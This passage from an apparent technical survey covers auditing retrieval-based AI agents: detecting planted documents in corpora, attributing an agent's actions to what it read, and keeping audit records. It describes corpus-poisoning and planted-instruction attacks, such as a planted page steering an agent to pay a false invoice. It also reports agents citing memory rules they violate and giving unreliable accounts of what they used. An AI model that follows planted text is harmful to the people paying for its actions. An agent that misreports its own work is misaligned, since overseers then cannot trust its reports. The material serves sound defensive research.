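- fluent text optimised for retrieval;
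- fluent false text without any optimisation.

Researchers testing a detector would compare each planted document with genuine documents from the same search results. Random documents would make the task too easy, because the detector could succeed by recognising the subject of the query. The genuine set should also include tables, source code and pages about little-known people, since these are likely to cause false alarms.

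All the detectors should get the same training examples. The most important comparison is between a linear probe on the raw embeddings and one on the sparse codes. Other useful baselines are distance from the average embedding, perplexity, GMTP, and an SAE with random parts. To find out whether the sparse codes improve detection beyond the simpler signals, the researchers should also combine those signals into one classifier and train it with and without the codes.

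They should then leave each of the four kinds of planted document out of the training set in turn and test on it, because a detector that works only on attacks it has seen would be of limited use. The main result should be the share of planted documents caught at a fixed, low rate of false alarms, such as one in a thousand genuine documents. At a higher rate, a detector that scans a whole index would flag too many genuine documents.

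A second part of the experiment would test whether the labels help human auditors decide which flagged documents were planted. The auditors would see feature lists for only half of the documents. If the lists made their decisions faster or more accurate, an SAE could be worth using even if a linear probe were the better automatic detector. If features improved neither the combined classifier nor the auditors' decisions, there would be little reason to use an SAE to detect planted documents.

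## Tracing an agent's action to the documents it read

When an agent does something wrong, such as paying a false invoice, an investigator can list the documents it had read. Any of them may have had no effect, so the investigator also needs evidence that removing a particular document would have changed how likely the agent was to act that way.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sources that support a statement from sources that cause a model to make it. If a model misreads a passage and writes something false, no source supports the statement, yet the misread passage caused it. An investigator who looks only for supporting text would miss that passage.

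### Leaving one document out

The simplest measure of influence is the *leave-one-out effect*, which is the change in an action's probability when one document is missing from the model's input:

$$\text{effect}_i=P(\text{action}\mid\text{all documents})-P(\text{action}\mid\text{all documents except }i)$$

Suppose an agent takes an action with probability 0.80 when its input contains five documents, and with probability 0.30 when the third is missing. The third document's effect is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. A negative effect would mean the document made the action less likely.

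If the model's token probabilities are available, the investigator can calculate the probability of the exact text the agent wrote. This takes one run per document, but it covers only one wording of the action. Otherwise, the investigator can run the step many times and count how often the agent takes the action. The margin of error on an effect of 0.50 is about ±0.27 with 20 runs for each input and about ±0.12 with 100.

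Removing a document also differs from the retriever never having returned it. If the retriever had left out the third document, the sixth-ranked one would have entered the top five. If the sixth makes the same claim, the action's probability might fall only to 0.75. The investigator should therefore test the input both without a replacement and with the next-ranked document in place of the removed one.

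*CUE-R* (2026) tested Qwen-3 8B and GPT-5.2 on questions that require several facts, removing, replacing or duplicating a single retrieved item each time. Removing or replacing an item sharply reduced the number of correct answers, while duplicating one had a milder effect.

A document's influence needn't reflect its reliability. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites evidence that when retrieved documents conflict, models mostly follow the ones most relevant to the query and largely ignore signs of credibility, such as the source.

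### When documents repeat each other

Leave-one-out effects can be badly misleading if two documents contain the same information. Suppose documents A and B both say that a supplier has a new bank account, and the agent's probability of paying into that account is as follows.

| Documents in the input | Probability of payment |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 |
| A only | 0.78 |
| B only | 0.78 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

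Removing either document lowers the probability by 0.02, but removing both lowers it by 0.60. An investigator who tested one document at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributed to the action.

In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long documents with charts and tables. About one in five questions in their main test sample needed a fact that also appeared outside the location the benchmark had marked as the evidence. For financial reports, 14 of 26 questions did.

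Researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly, hid the marked evidence, and asked the questions again. Then they hid every copy they had found of the fact.

| Model | Questions | Still correct with marked evidence hidden | Still correct with every known copy hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
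| Qwen3-4B | 25 | 76% | 20% |

The samples are small, but the differences are large for all four models. GPT-6.1 Sol still answered more than half of the questions after every known copy was gone. It also kept 33% of its correct answers when Yuan and colleagues hid the only place where the fact appeared. It could apparently work out or guess some answers without the evidence.

Removing all copies of a fact tests whether the answer depends on that fact. Yuan and colleagues point out that this test can't show which copy the model used. But finding every copy matters more to an investigator who wants to clean a corpus, because deleting only one would leave the agent just as likely to repeat its mistake.

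The investigator first has to find the copies. Embeddings can be used to find documents to group, but documents with similar embeddings may contradict each other, like the passages that put Macungie in two different counties, so someone has to check that the grouped documents make the same claim. Yuan and colleagues found copies automatically for three of the models, and hiding those copies produced 78% of the additional effect of hiding all the annotated copies.

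Another approach is the *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory that averages a document's effect over every order in which the documents could be added to the input. In the bank-account example, document A adds 0.58 if it comes first and 0.02 if it comes after B, so its Shapley value is 0.30. B's value is also 0.30, and the two add up to the full 0.60. An exact calculation requires the action's probability for every subset of documents. This is practical for five documents, which have 32 subsets, but not for 98 sentences, which have about 3 × 10²⁹.

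### Removing random subsets

*ContextCite* estimates influence from a small random sample of subsets. It usually works on sentences, although the same method can score whole documents. It has three steps:

1. Make copies of the input, each time keeping every sentence with probability ½.
2. Calculate the probability p of the original response for each copy.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts this probability from the sentences present:

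$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)}\approx b+\sum_j w_j v_j$$

Here v_j is 1 if sentence j is present and 0 if missing, and the weight w_j is that sentence's score. The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability must stay between 0 and 1. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights, so most sentences get a score of zero.

In one example, 32 subsets were enough to score 98 sentences. This can work because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If s of d sentences matter, the number of subsets needed grows roughly as s log d.

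Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring sentences and measuring how much less likely the response became. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of removing random subsets. With 32 subsets, *ContextCite* matched or beat leave-one-out effects, attention, gradients and embedding similarity. The result for embedding similarity is relevant to retrieval because it suggests that a sentence's similarity to a statement is a poor substitute for measuring its influence.

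In tests with malicious instructions planted in the input, *ContextCite* ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. It is therefore useful for investigating a known incident, but it can't detect attacks on its own, because some source ranks first even when there is no attack.

The scores can fail when many sources repeat one another. Suppose five documents make the same claim, and the action has probability 0.80 if at least one is present and 0.20 if none is. For simplicity, suppose also that the formula predicts the probability instead of the log-odds. Adding a document then changes the probability only when the other four are absent, which is the case in one-sixteenth of subsets, so each document's weight is 0.60/16, or about 0.04. If there were only two such documents, each would have a weight of 0.30. An attacker who fills the top five with planted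 texts, as in the PoisonedRAG experiments, could therefore make them all look harmless. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few subsets and checking whether the formula predicts the results for those subsets before trusting the scores.

Removing sentences can also change the meaning of those that remain. If "He sometimes visits San Francisco" follows a sentence about Charlie, removing the earlier sentence may make "he" refer to someone else. Removing whole documents largely avoids this problem.

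With 32 subsets, the method takes 32 times as much computation as generating the response, although the runs can take place in parallel. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out effects with less computation. It can use a smaller model to discard unpromising sources, or score groups of sources before examining the best groups in detail. Both shortcuts are faster but somewhat less accurate. *TracLLM* (2025) adapts this kind of attribution to very long inputs, for which it reports that existing methods, including Shapley values, are too inaccurate or require too much computation.

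### From a bad answer to the planted text

Attribution methods for poisoned corpora can use more specific evidence, such as a false claim repeated in several documents. RAGForensics, a method from 2025, starts with an answer that a user has questioned. It prompts a language model to check which retrieved texts are responsible for the answer, so that the operator can remove them.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, describe a faster method called TRACE, which runs before the generator answers. For each retrieved document, it calculates how sensitive the generator's probability of writing "Yes, the answer is:" is to each token's input vector x_i:

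$$\text{influence}(x_i)=\left\lVert\nabla_{x_i}\log P(\text{``Yes, the answer is:''}\mid x)\right\rVert$$

TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each document, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. It joins neighbouring tokens into phrases and keeps those that recur in several documents. It then repeats the calculation with each phrase in place of "Yes, the answer is:" and raises an alarm if the same influential tokens recur. These tokens often include the false answer, which gives the investigator something specific to check.

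Chen and colleagues tested TRACE and RAGForensics on three generators and three datasets. TRACE detected 95% to 100% of PoisonedRAG attacks and took 1 to 9 seconds per question. RAGForensics detected 85% to 99% and took 5 to 17 seconds. But TRACE's settings in this comparison favoured detection, and the comparison leaves out false alarms. With more balanced settings, TRACE detected 88% of attacks and raised false alarms on 13% of clean searches.

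TRACE can also raise false alarms when honest documents agree with each other. On 17 clean searches that each returned at least three passages supporting the correct answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%. TRACE would miss a single planted document, because it requires the same phrase in at least three documents. Since it measures influence on a fixed phrase, an alarm doesn't show that the planted text changed the answer the user received.

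A document may be mostly genuine, with one false sentence or hidden instruction. Deleting the whole document would also delete accurate information, so *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, a method that tries to find the exact characters responsible for a bad answer. It needs a log of the query, the answer and the exact text that entered the prompt. Once someone reports a bad answer, RAGCharacter selects suspicious passages, hides them one at a time while leaving the surrounding text in place, and runs the generator again. If the bad answer disappears, the hidden text was probably necessary for it.

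This method works with closed models because it needs only their outputs. In tests with six language models and five types of attack, Cui and Liu report the best overall balance between finding the planted text and leaving out the text around it. But if the false claim appears in two places, each replay may still produce the bad answer.

### Signals inside the generator

Researchers with access to the generator's internal values can look for signs of an attack without running it on many altered inputs. One such value is *attention*, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token as it computes the next one. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, add up the attention that the answer's tokens pay to each document and divide by the document's length. They convert these totals into shares ŵ_j that sum to one across the n documents, and calculate the entropy:

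$$H=-\sum_{j=1}^{n}\hat w_j\log\hat w_j$$

Entropy is high when attention is evenly spread. If five documents each get a share of 0.2, the entropy is 1.61. If two planted documents get 0.4 each and the other three split the rest equally, it falls to 1.27. Ren and colleagues found similar concentration in poisoned answers and built a detector, D-SCAN, from several such measures. They also found that models were more confident in their poisoned answers than in their clean ones, so a filter that flags uncertain answers would miss these attacks.

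*AUC* is the chance that a detector gives a random poisoned example a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. D-SCAN's AUC was between 0.83 and 0.93 on three datasets, compared with 0.71 to 0.75 for RevPRAG, an earlier detector that looks for unusual activations in the generator. These figures use ten answers per question. With a single answer, D-SCAN's AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.88.

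All three datasets contain questions that require several documents, so without an attack the model's attention would naturally spread across them. A question with only one good source among five documents might concentrate attention in the same way an attack does. D-SCAN also detected planted documents when the attack failed to produce the false answer, which is useful for security but means that high attention to a document doesn't prove it influenced the answer. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, attention was almost as good as *ContextCite* at identifying influential sentences for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini.

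Sparse autoencoders can also read the generator's internal states. Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, use them to detect *unfaithful* answers, which contradict the retrieved documents or add details that the documents don't contain. Their detector, RAGLens, works as follows:

1. It takes the generator's state at each token of the answer and converts it to a sparse code.
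2. It records the highest activation of each feature anywhere in the answer.
3. It keeps the features that are most informative about faithfulness in labelled examples.
4. It learns a curve for each feature that shows how its activation affects the risk, and adds up the results.

Because the final score is a sum, a person can see which features raised it and at which words. In Llama3.1-8B, one feature responds to unsupported numbers and dates. It was active on "at the age of 34" in an answer whose source never mentioned an age. Another is active on words the source supports, and it lowers the estimated risk.

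On answers written by Llama2-7B, RAGLens had an AUC of 0.84 on one dataset and 0.88 on another, compared with 0.75 and 0.79 for the best earlier method. When Xiong and colleagues gave the model RAGLens's warnings about particular words and asked it to revise its answers, the share that human judges found unfaithful fell from 71% to 56%. That comparison used only 45 answers.

RAGLens depends heavily on varied training data. A detector trained on AggreFact, which covers a single task, had an AUC of only 0.53 on the broader RAGTruth dataset, while one trained on RAGTruth had an AUC of 0.80 on AggreFact. It is also unclear how much of RAGLens's lead over other methods comes from the SAE. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that in another set of classification tasks, the advantage of SAE features shrank when ordinary probes could also combine information from all the tokens.

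RAGLens wouldn't catch an agent that accurately repeats a planted falsehood, because that answer is faithful to its source. It is better at showing that a model invented a detail, in which case the detail didn't come from any retrieved document.

### Limiting one document's effect on another

A planted document can affect the answer directly and also change how the generator processes other documents. In a standard language model, each token can attend to all earlier tokens, so the internal states for a genuine passage may depend on a planted passage that came before it.

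Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) block this indirect effect in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*. Their method, SDAG, lets tokens in a document attend to the task instructions and to earlier tokens in the same document, but not to any other document. The question and the answer come after the documents, and their tokens can still attend to everything before them.

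SDAG prevents a planted document from altering the states of the genuine ones, though the answer can still use the planted document. In tests with three generators, it substantially reduced the share of answers that gave the attacker's claim. It consistently beat other defences when there was only one planted document, the case that clustering and TRACE handle badly. Without an attack, it made answers less accurate until Dekel and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the generator. It works only on models whose attention the operator can change.

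The same restriction could make leave-one-out effects easier to interpret. Removing one document would leave the model's internal states for the others almost unchanged, so any effect on the answer would come mainly from the model no longer reading that document. The problem of repeated information would remain.

Dekel and colleagues also found that attacks worked better when the planted document's embedding was close to those of the genuine documents. A planted document that is hard to distinguish by its embedding may therefore also be more likely to influence the generator's output.

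### Explaining selection and explaining use

An SAE trained on the retriever's embeddings can help explain why a document entered the agent's input, and one trained on the generator's states can help explain what the model did with it. The two SAEs take their features from different networks, so a feature in one has no direct counterpart in the other.

In the retinoid search, for example, sparse features helped explain why the passage about acne patients outranked the correct one, but they can't show whether an agent would have followed the acne advice. RAGLens could flag a testing schedule that wasn't in any of the documents, but it couldn't explain why the retriever missed the correct passage.

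No published study seems to have combined retrieval using SAE features with the use of SAEs in the generator. Lamsiyah and colleagues survey both, including several generator uses such as changing whether a model relies on its documents or its memory, but treat them as separate lines of work. They warn that a system combining several of these uses would need testing as a whole, since errors can pass from one stage to the next.

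An experiment could connect the selection of a document to the agent's use of it without matching the features. Researchers would erase one feature from the document's embedding, run the search again and give the new results to the agent. If the document dropped out of the results and the action became less likely, the feature would have affected the action through retrieval. Researchers would also need to erase unrelated features as a control, because almost any change to the search results could affect what the agent does.

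Editing a generator feature to test its role is less straightforward. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route the model hadn't been using before. They also note that a model may have several internal routes to the same answer, so removing a feature it uses can leave the answer unchanged. Similarly, removing one document can leave the answer unchanged when another document repeats the same information.

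### Influence through notes and summaries

An agent that acts over many steps can keep using a claim after the document it came from is no longer in its input. Suppose an agent reads a planted page about a supplier's new bank account at step 3, writes the account number in its notes, and makes a payment at step 20. If the page is no longer in the input at step 20, attribution at that step will trace the payment to the note. If the page is still there, the note repeats its claim, so removing either one alone may have little effect on the payment.

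*ContextCite* can have the same difficulty within a single response. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the previous sentence, so the method may find no source for it even though the birth year came from a document.

To trace the influence backwards, an investigator first tests which notes, summaries and documents affected the payment. If a note did, the investigator goes back to the step where the agent wrote it and tests which parts of the agent's input at that step affected the note. This only works if the system kept the input for both steps.

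The other option is to remove the page at step 3 and let the agent continue from there. This measures the page's total effect, including any later searches it led to. But in the new run, the agent may find the same claim on another page and make the payment anyway, even though the first page caused the payment in the original run.

Testing every document this way would take a lot of compute. The research agents in the BrowseComp-Plus tests made 24 to 42 searches per question and received five documents per search, or 120 to 210 results in total. Twenty reruns for each result would mean 2,400 to 4,200 partial runs per question. Working backwards from the action takes much less compute because it leaves out most of the documents.

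### Cited use and actual use

Asking the agent which documents it used takes even less work, but the agent may cite a document that had no effect or omit one that it used. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who work with coding agents. Eleven couldn't tell whether the agent had used, ignored or misapplied a particular item in its memory. Seven had tried asking the agent to repeat what it remembered, which left them relying on the agent's own account.

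The researchers built a system, also called MemoSync, that shows a developer which memory items the agent is about to use. The agent cites items as it applies them. Afterwards, an audit in a separate copy of the conversation gives each item one of four verdicts: it shaped the agent's work, the agent violated it, it didn't apply, or it had no visible effect. MemoSync marks whether each verdict rests on the agent's citations or on the audit's findings.

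In one example from the paper, the agent cites a rule that the server must recalculate order totals, but takes the total from the customer's request, which the rule forbids. In another, it breaks a rule that prices must be stored as whole numbers of cents, and the audit finds 12.5 where the rule requires 1250. An audit based on citations would have misjudged the first case and could have missed the second.

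Zhang and colleagues compared MemoSync with two common set-ups, automatic memory and a shared text file, in a study of 132 people who each completed four coding sessions. After each session, participants rated from 1 to 5 how fully the agent had applied each memory item, and a language model rated the finished code on the same scale. The average gap between the two ratings was 0.19 with MemoSync, 0.42 with automatic memory and 0.38 with the shared text file. Participants didn't systematically overestimate or underestimate the agent's use of its memory in any group.

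People can therefore judge more accurately whether an agent followed its memory if they see item-by-item evidence. But the ratings measure whether the code matches the stored item, not whether the item influenced the code. An agent may store prices in cents because it learned to do so in training, much as one agent in the *Memorix* experiment followed a rule it had never seen.

The judgment that an item "shaped" the work also comes from a language model that reads the conversation and may share the agent's blind spots. For an important action, an investigator can test this judgment by deleting the item, along with any notes that repeat it, and rerunning the step several times.

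## Running a retrieval audit on a working agent

To trace an action back to a document, an investigator needs a record of what the agent read. Much of that text may have arrived without an embedding search, so the audit starts with a list of the ways text can reach the agent.

### Routes into the agent's input

| Route | Example | What an embedding audit can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | A search of company documents | The similarity score |
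| Combined search | A product that merges embedding and keyword rankings | Only the embedding part of the ranking |
| Keyword search | A coding agent looking for a function name | Nothing, but the matching words explain the result |
| Web search | A query to an outside search engine | Nothing, unless the provider reveals its embeddings |
| Files opened directly | A report whose path the agent already knows | Nothing |
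| Rule files | Project instructions that load before the agent starts | Nothing |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions | The selection, if the memory system searches by embedding |

An auditor can compute an embedding for any text, however it reached the agent. The embedding's sparse code would then describe what the text is about, but not why the agent received it.

Rule files are easy to overlook. In *Memorix*, Zhang and colleagues explain that a rule file can import other files, and that a rule file in a subfolder takes effect only when the agent opens something in that folder. Claude Code reads rules from CLAUDE.md but ignores AGENTS.md, a name that many other agents use. When the researchers put the same rules in AGENTS.md instead, the number of runs that followed them fell from 32 to 14 out of 36. A retrieval log would not show the cause, because no search took place.

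### How far agents rely on keyword search

Coding agents are the clearest example of how an embedding audit could miss nearly everything an agent reads. According to *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026), commercial assistants such as Copilot Workspace, Claude Code and Gemini Code Assist mostly search with grep, a tool that finds exact text patterns in files without using embeddings.

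Keyword search can also work well for research agents. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) built an agent that searches only with BM25 and tested it on BrowseComp-Plus. Each search ranks up to 1,000 documents but shows the agent excerpts from only five. The agent can then look further down the list or open a document. The table compares this agent with two earlier ones that also used GPT-5 but received the top five results directly.

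| Retriever | Correct answers | Needed evidence found by the search | Needed evidence shown to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, top five | 58.3% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3 embeddings, top five | 73.0% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Pi-Serini, tuned BM25 | 74.6% | 90.5% | 62.7% |

Pi-Serini answered about as many questions correctly as the agent with embeddings. Its 90.5% recall is inflated because it counts every document in lists of up to 1,000. Pi-Serini saw less of the evidence than the agent with embeddings, so its tools and instructions probably explain part of its success. With the newer GPT-5.5, Pi-Serini answered 83.1% of the questions correctly.

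The BM25 settings also made a big difference. Hsu and colleagues set the parameter a to 25, which suits long documents. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word then count 7.4 times as much as one, compared with 1.74 times at a = 0.9. This setting could also make it easier for an attacker to promote a page by repeating a word, so a keyword route needs its own checks for planted text.

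Results for an agent's memory are similar but depend on the software around the model. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) tested ten combinations of model and agent software on 116 questions about long conversations. When search results went straight into the model's input, grep beat embedding search in all ten, by between 1.7 and 23.3 percentage points. When the results went into a file that the agent had to open, embedding search was more accurate in five. This change reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's Codex with grep from 93.1% to 55.2%.

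The researchers' own agent software also put 15 embedding-search results into the agent's input before its first search. An agent whose only search tool is grep can therefore still depend on embeddings, and an auditor has to inspect the full input to find out whether it does.

Many systems will probably continue to use both embeddings and keyword search. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, tested searches for the files that a programmer would need to edit. On four sets of Python tasks, embeddings beat BM25 over whole files by 0.03 to 0.13 in NDCG@10. The lead disappeared when a language model added likely function and file names to the BM25 query. Merging the two rankings beat either one alone, and the researchers found no way to predict which ranking would do better on a given query. An auditor of a merged system therefore needs both scores for every result.

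### What to record for each retrieval

An ordinary retrieval index records very little of what an investigator needs. *ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) points out that an index typically links an embedding and a chunk number to some text, but doesn't record the author or version, or provide any way to reconstruct the index as it was on an earlier date. The paper describes a procurement agent that approves a vendor under an outdated risk policy. The index contains both the old and new policies, and six months later nobody can establish which one the agent read.

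Reading the wrong version of a document can be worse than reading no document. Zhang and colleagues gave agents documentation for the programming library Torch. The agents passed 75.6% of tasks with the correct version, 71.1% with no documentation and 37.8% with other versions. Two versions of a page may have almost the same embedding, so similarity and sparse features are unlikely to distinguish them reliably.

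The following record would support the tests described in earlier sections.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| The agent's query, the rewritten query and its embedding | The search may have used different text from what the agent wrote |
| Each document's identifier, author, date and *hash* | A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if the text does |
| Ranks and scores from embedding search, keyword search and any reranker | They show which component selected the document |
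| The same details for documents just below the cut-off | A test that removes a document may need the next one as a replacement |
| Versions of the encoder, index, SAE and labels | Feature 206 has a different meaning in another dictionary |
| Sparse codes of the query and documents | They let the auditor compare features without recomputing them |
| The exact text that entered the input, and when | The agent may have seen only an excerpt |

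The last row matters because retrieved text often goes unread. Pi-Serini keeps separate lists of the documents that searches returned, that the agent saw as excerpts, that it opened, and that it cited. With GPT-5.5, the searches returned 94.7% of the needed evidence, the agent saw excerpts from 73.6%, and it opened or cited 58.9%. A log of search results alone would overstate how much of the evidence the agent saw, and even the separate lists don't show which documents influenced it.

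Sparse codes take up little space. With k = 64, each code takes 384 bytes, made up of 64 two-byte feature numbers and 64 four-byte activations. A million documents therefore need 384 megabytes, compared with about 4.1 gigabytes for embeddings of 1,024 four-byte numbers. The system can store each code once per document version and refer to it in later logs. It should keep the embeddings too, because a new dictionary can produce new codes from them. Since attackers can partly rebuild a text from its embedding, the logs need access rules as strict as those for the documents.

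Rerunning an old query is a poor substitute for saving its results. Sulpovar and colleagues ran 50 queries 20 times each on an index of 1,060 documents. For each query, BM25 returned the same three documents every time, but an approximate embedding search gave varying results for 40 of the queries. The test exaggerates the problem for a stable index, because the researchers rebuilt the index every five runs with the documents in a different order and set the search to examine very few candidates. The first author's company also develops the software that the paper proposes. But operators do rebuild their indexes, so an investigator can't assume that a search today will return what the agent saw last month.

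For web pages and other live data, the system has to save the content itself. *ContextNest* proposes storing a copy of such results for 30 days unless someone marks it to be kept longer. Thirty days would have been too short in the procurement example. The storage period should be at least as long as people usually take to notice a bad action.

Researchers have paid less attention to these records than to retrieval itself. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving that information, 88 with auditing its use, 66 with forgetting it, and 27 with rollback, which means undoing the effects of bad information. The collection isn't complete, but most of the searches used to build it targeted work on governance and recovery, so the shortage is unlikely to come from neglecting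 those subjects.

Ding and colleagues also explain why an audit often can't make up for missing records. If an agent condenses several documents into a note without recording the sources, an investigator can't later trace the note back to them. Deleting a planted document also leaves the note in place. Each note should therefore list the document versions in the agent's input when it was written, so that an operator can find everything that might repeat a false claim.

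### Comparing two snapshots of the corpus

Records of individual searches can't show what has entered the corpus but hasn't yet reached an agent. To look for new or growing themes, an auditor can compare the index at two dates:

1. Encode both snapshots with the same encoder and SAE.
2. For each feature, calculate the share of documents in which it is active at each date.
3. List the features whose shares changed most, and check their labels against the documents.
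4. Find out who added the documents behind any unexplained change.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this kind of comparison in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B, a large language model, and used an SAE with 65,536 features to produce a sparse code for each token. They then kept each feature's highest activation in each text.

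The first tests of the method used datasets with known differences, such as film descriptions from different genres. A separate language model scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the five most changed features matched the true difference. The SAE averaged 0.75 for film genres and 0.80 for changes of tone. GPT-5, which read the texts and described the main difference, scored 0.90 and 0.78.

The SAE did better when the researchers compared one model's answers with those of nine others. On average, the differences it found were larger and more likely to hold up when a language model checked them. The most striking was that Grok-4 offered further help about 46 percentage points more often than the next model, but a method that used only language models found almost the same trait.

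The language-model methods used about 2 to 8 times as many tokens as the SAE. The saving was largest in the ten-model comparison, where the SAE could reuse each text's code. In comparisons of two datasets, the language-model methods used only 1.8 to 2.4 times as many tokens, and the SAE's findings covered a similar or slightly smaller share of the differences. A single comparison of two snapshots would probably save about that much, while monthly comparisons could save more by reusing old codes. The tokens come from different models, so the difference in price could be larger or smaller.

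Jiang and colleagues reported only features whose share differed by more than three percentage points. In a corpus of a million documents, three points is 30,000 documents. An attacker who planted 100 documents would change a feature's share by at most 0.01 points.

Comparing only new documents with the rest makes a small campaign easier to see. Suppose operators add 10,000 documents in a month, 100 of them planted, and the planted ones share a feature that is normally active in 0.2% of documents. The auditor would expect about 20 new documents with the feature but find about 120. The change is only one percentage point, so the auditor should rank features by how far their counts exceed the expected ones. Ordinary events also cause such jumps. For example, a product launch could produce hundreds of genuine documents on one subject in a week.

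### Unexpected pairs and a learned phrase

The toolkit can also look for two features that occur together surprisingly often. It measures this with *normalised pointwise mutual information*:

$$\text{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

Here p(i) is the share of texts with feature i, and p(i, j) is the share with both features. The result is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they occur only together. To avoid obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the researchers ignored pairs with similar labels.

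In one test, ten artificial texts with odd combinations of features, such as Croatian with many emojis or baseball rules in slang, were hidden among 990 ordinary ones. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) method recovered these combinations, while a language model that read the same texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

The hidden texts made up 1% of that collection, which is far more than most attackers would plant. In a corpus of a million documents, 100 planted ones might share two features that are each active in 10,000 documents overall. Chance alone would give about 100 documents with both features, and the planted ones would raise this to about 200. The NPMI would be only 0.08, well below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers used in one of their tests. The method could still find the planted documents if both features were very rare elsewhere.

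The most useful example for an auditor comes from the training data of the language model Tulu-3. In a sample of 10,000 training examples, the toolkit showed that mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts tended to appear with "hope" in the answers. The researchers read the examples and found that many answers to mathematics problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct".

To test whether Tulu-3 had learned the habit, they then wrote new prompts with different combinations of these properties. Tulu-3 often produced the phrase when a problem had several parts and a named character, sometimes even when the problem was about programming. The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the examples, not from an attack on the data. The language-model baseline did not find the pattern.

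These features come from a model that reads the texts, so they can't explain a retriever's scores. But an auditor could use them on rule files, web pages and anything else the agent reads without embedding search. They may also capture how a text is written. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings found a text about loops, while the toolkit found one that repeated itself. An auditor might look for documents that give orders to an AI assistant, although the researchers did not test this.

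The dictionary had labels for only 61,521 of its features, a gap that matters for such a search. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because its supplier had removed many harmful ones. An auditor should check that the dictionary still covers the subjects of greatest concern.

### How many alarms people must check

Even an accurate detector can produce too many alarms if it scans a whole corpus. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 documents are planted. A detector that catches 95% of planted documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would raise 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of 999,900), so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. At five minutes each, checking them all would take one person about 21 working weeks.

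Checking only the documents that agents retrieve reduces the work. In the table, the agents retrieve 2,000 different documents in a day, and ten of them are planted. The detector's error rates are the same in both columns.

| | Whole corpus | One day's retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Planted documents | 100 | 10 |
| True alarms | 95 | 9.5 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 19.9 |
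| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 32% |
| Time to check, at five minutes each | 841 hours | 2.5 hours |

The total falls because there are fewer documents to check. The share of alarms that are real rises only because planted documents are more common among those that agents retrieve, which is likely if attackers designed them to be retrieved. With one planted document among the 2,000, only about 5% of alarms would be real.

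The false-alarm rate may also be higher for retrieved documents. At 5%, roughly the highest rate for GMTP, there would be about 100 false alarms a day, and the share of alarms that are real would fall from 32% to 9%.

Checking documents only when an agent retrieves them misses those that haven't been retrieved yet, including any designed to appear only when a request contains a particular phrase. An operator could scan each new document with a strict threshold, then check it again when an agent first retrieves it. People wouldn't need to review an unchanged document again unless the alarm depended on the query.

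Another option is to flag a document only when two detectors agree. If their errors were independent, they would flag 0.01% of clean documents, or about 100 in the million, and still catch 90 of the 100 planted ones. In practice, the same tables, source code and unusual names may trigger false alarms in both, so the operator has to measure how often both flag the same clean document.

The operator must also decide what the agent does until someone reviews an alarm. If the system withholds every flagged document and the agent reads five per search, a 1% false-alarm rate would remove at least one genuine document from about 5% of searches. That may be acceptable when the agent is about to make a payment, but not during routine research.

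To estimate how many planted documents the detector misses, an operator can add harmless test documents to a copy of the index and count how many the detector catches. Reviewing only the alarms isn't enough, because missed documents don't trigger any. The test documents should include fluent falsehoods as well as gibberish.

### Keeping the audit up to date

If an operator changes the encoder, the audit needs new embeddings, a new dictionary, new labels and new detector thresholds. The operator should keep the old encoder and dictionary as long as someone might need to investigate an action that relied on them.

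Even retraining an SAE with the same encoder can disrupt a comparison over time, because some features may not reappear. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how many features reappeared when researchers retrained an SAE from different random weights. After training on a billion tokens, about 64% reappeared with k = 64, 56% with k = 128, and almost none with k = 256. Measurements from a single training run predicted fairly well which features would reappear (AUC 0.87), so an auditor may be able to identify features unlikely to reappear without training several SAEs.

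These SAEs were trained on tokens, so the figures may differ for whole-document embeddings. If the figures do hold there, an auditor faces a conflict, because a larger k preserves the search ranking better.

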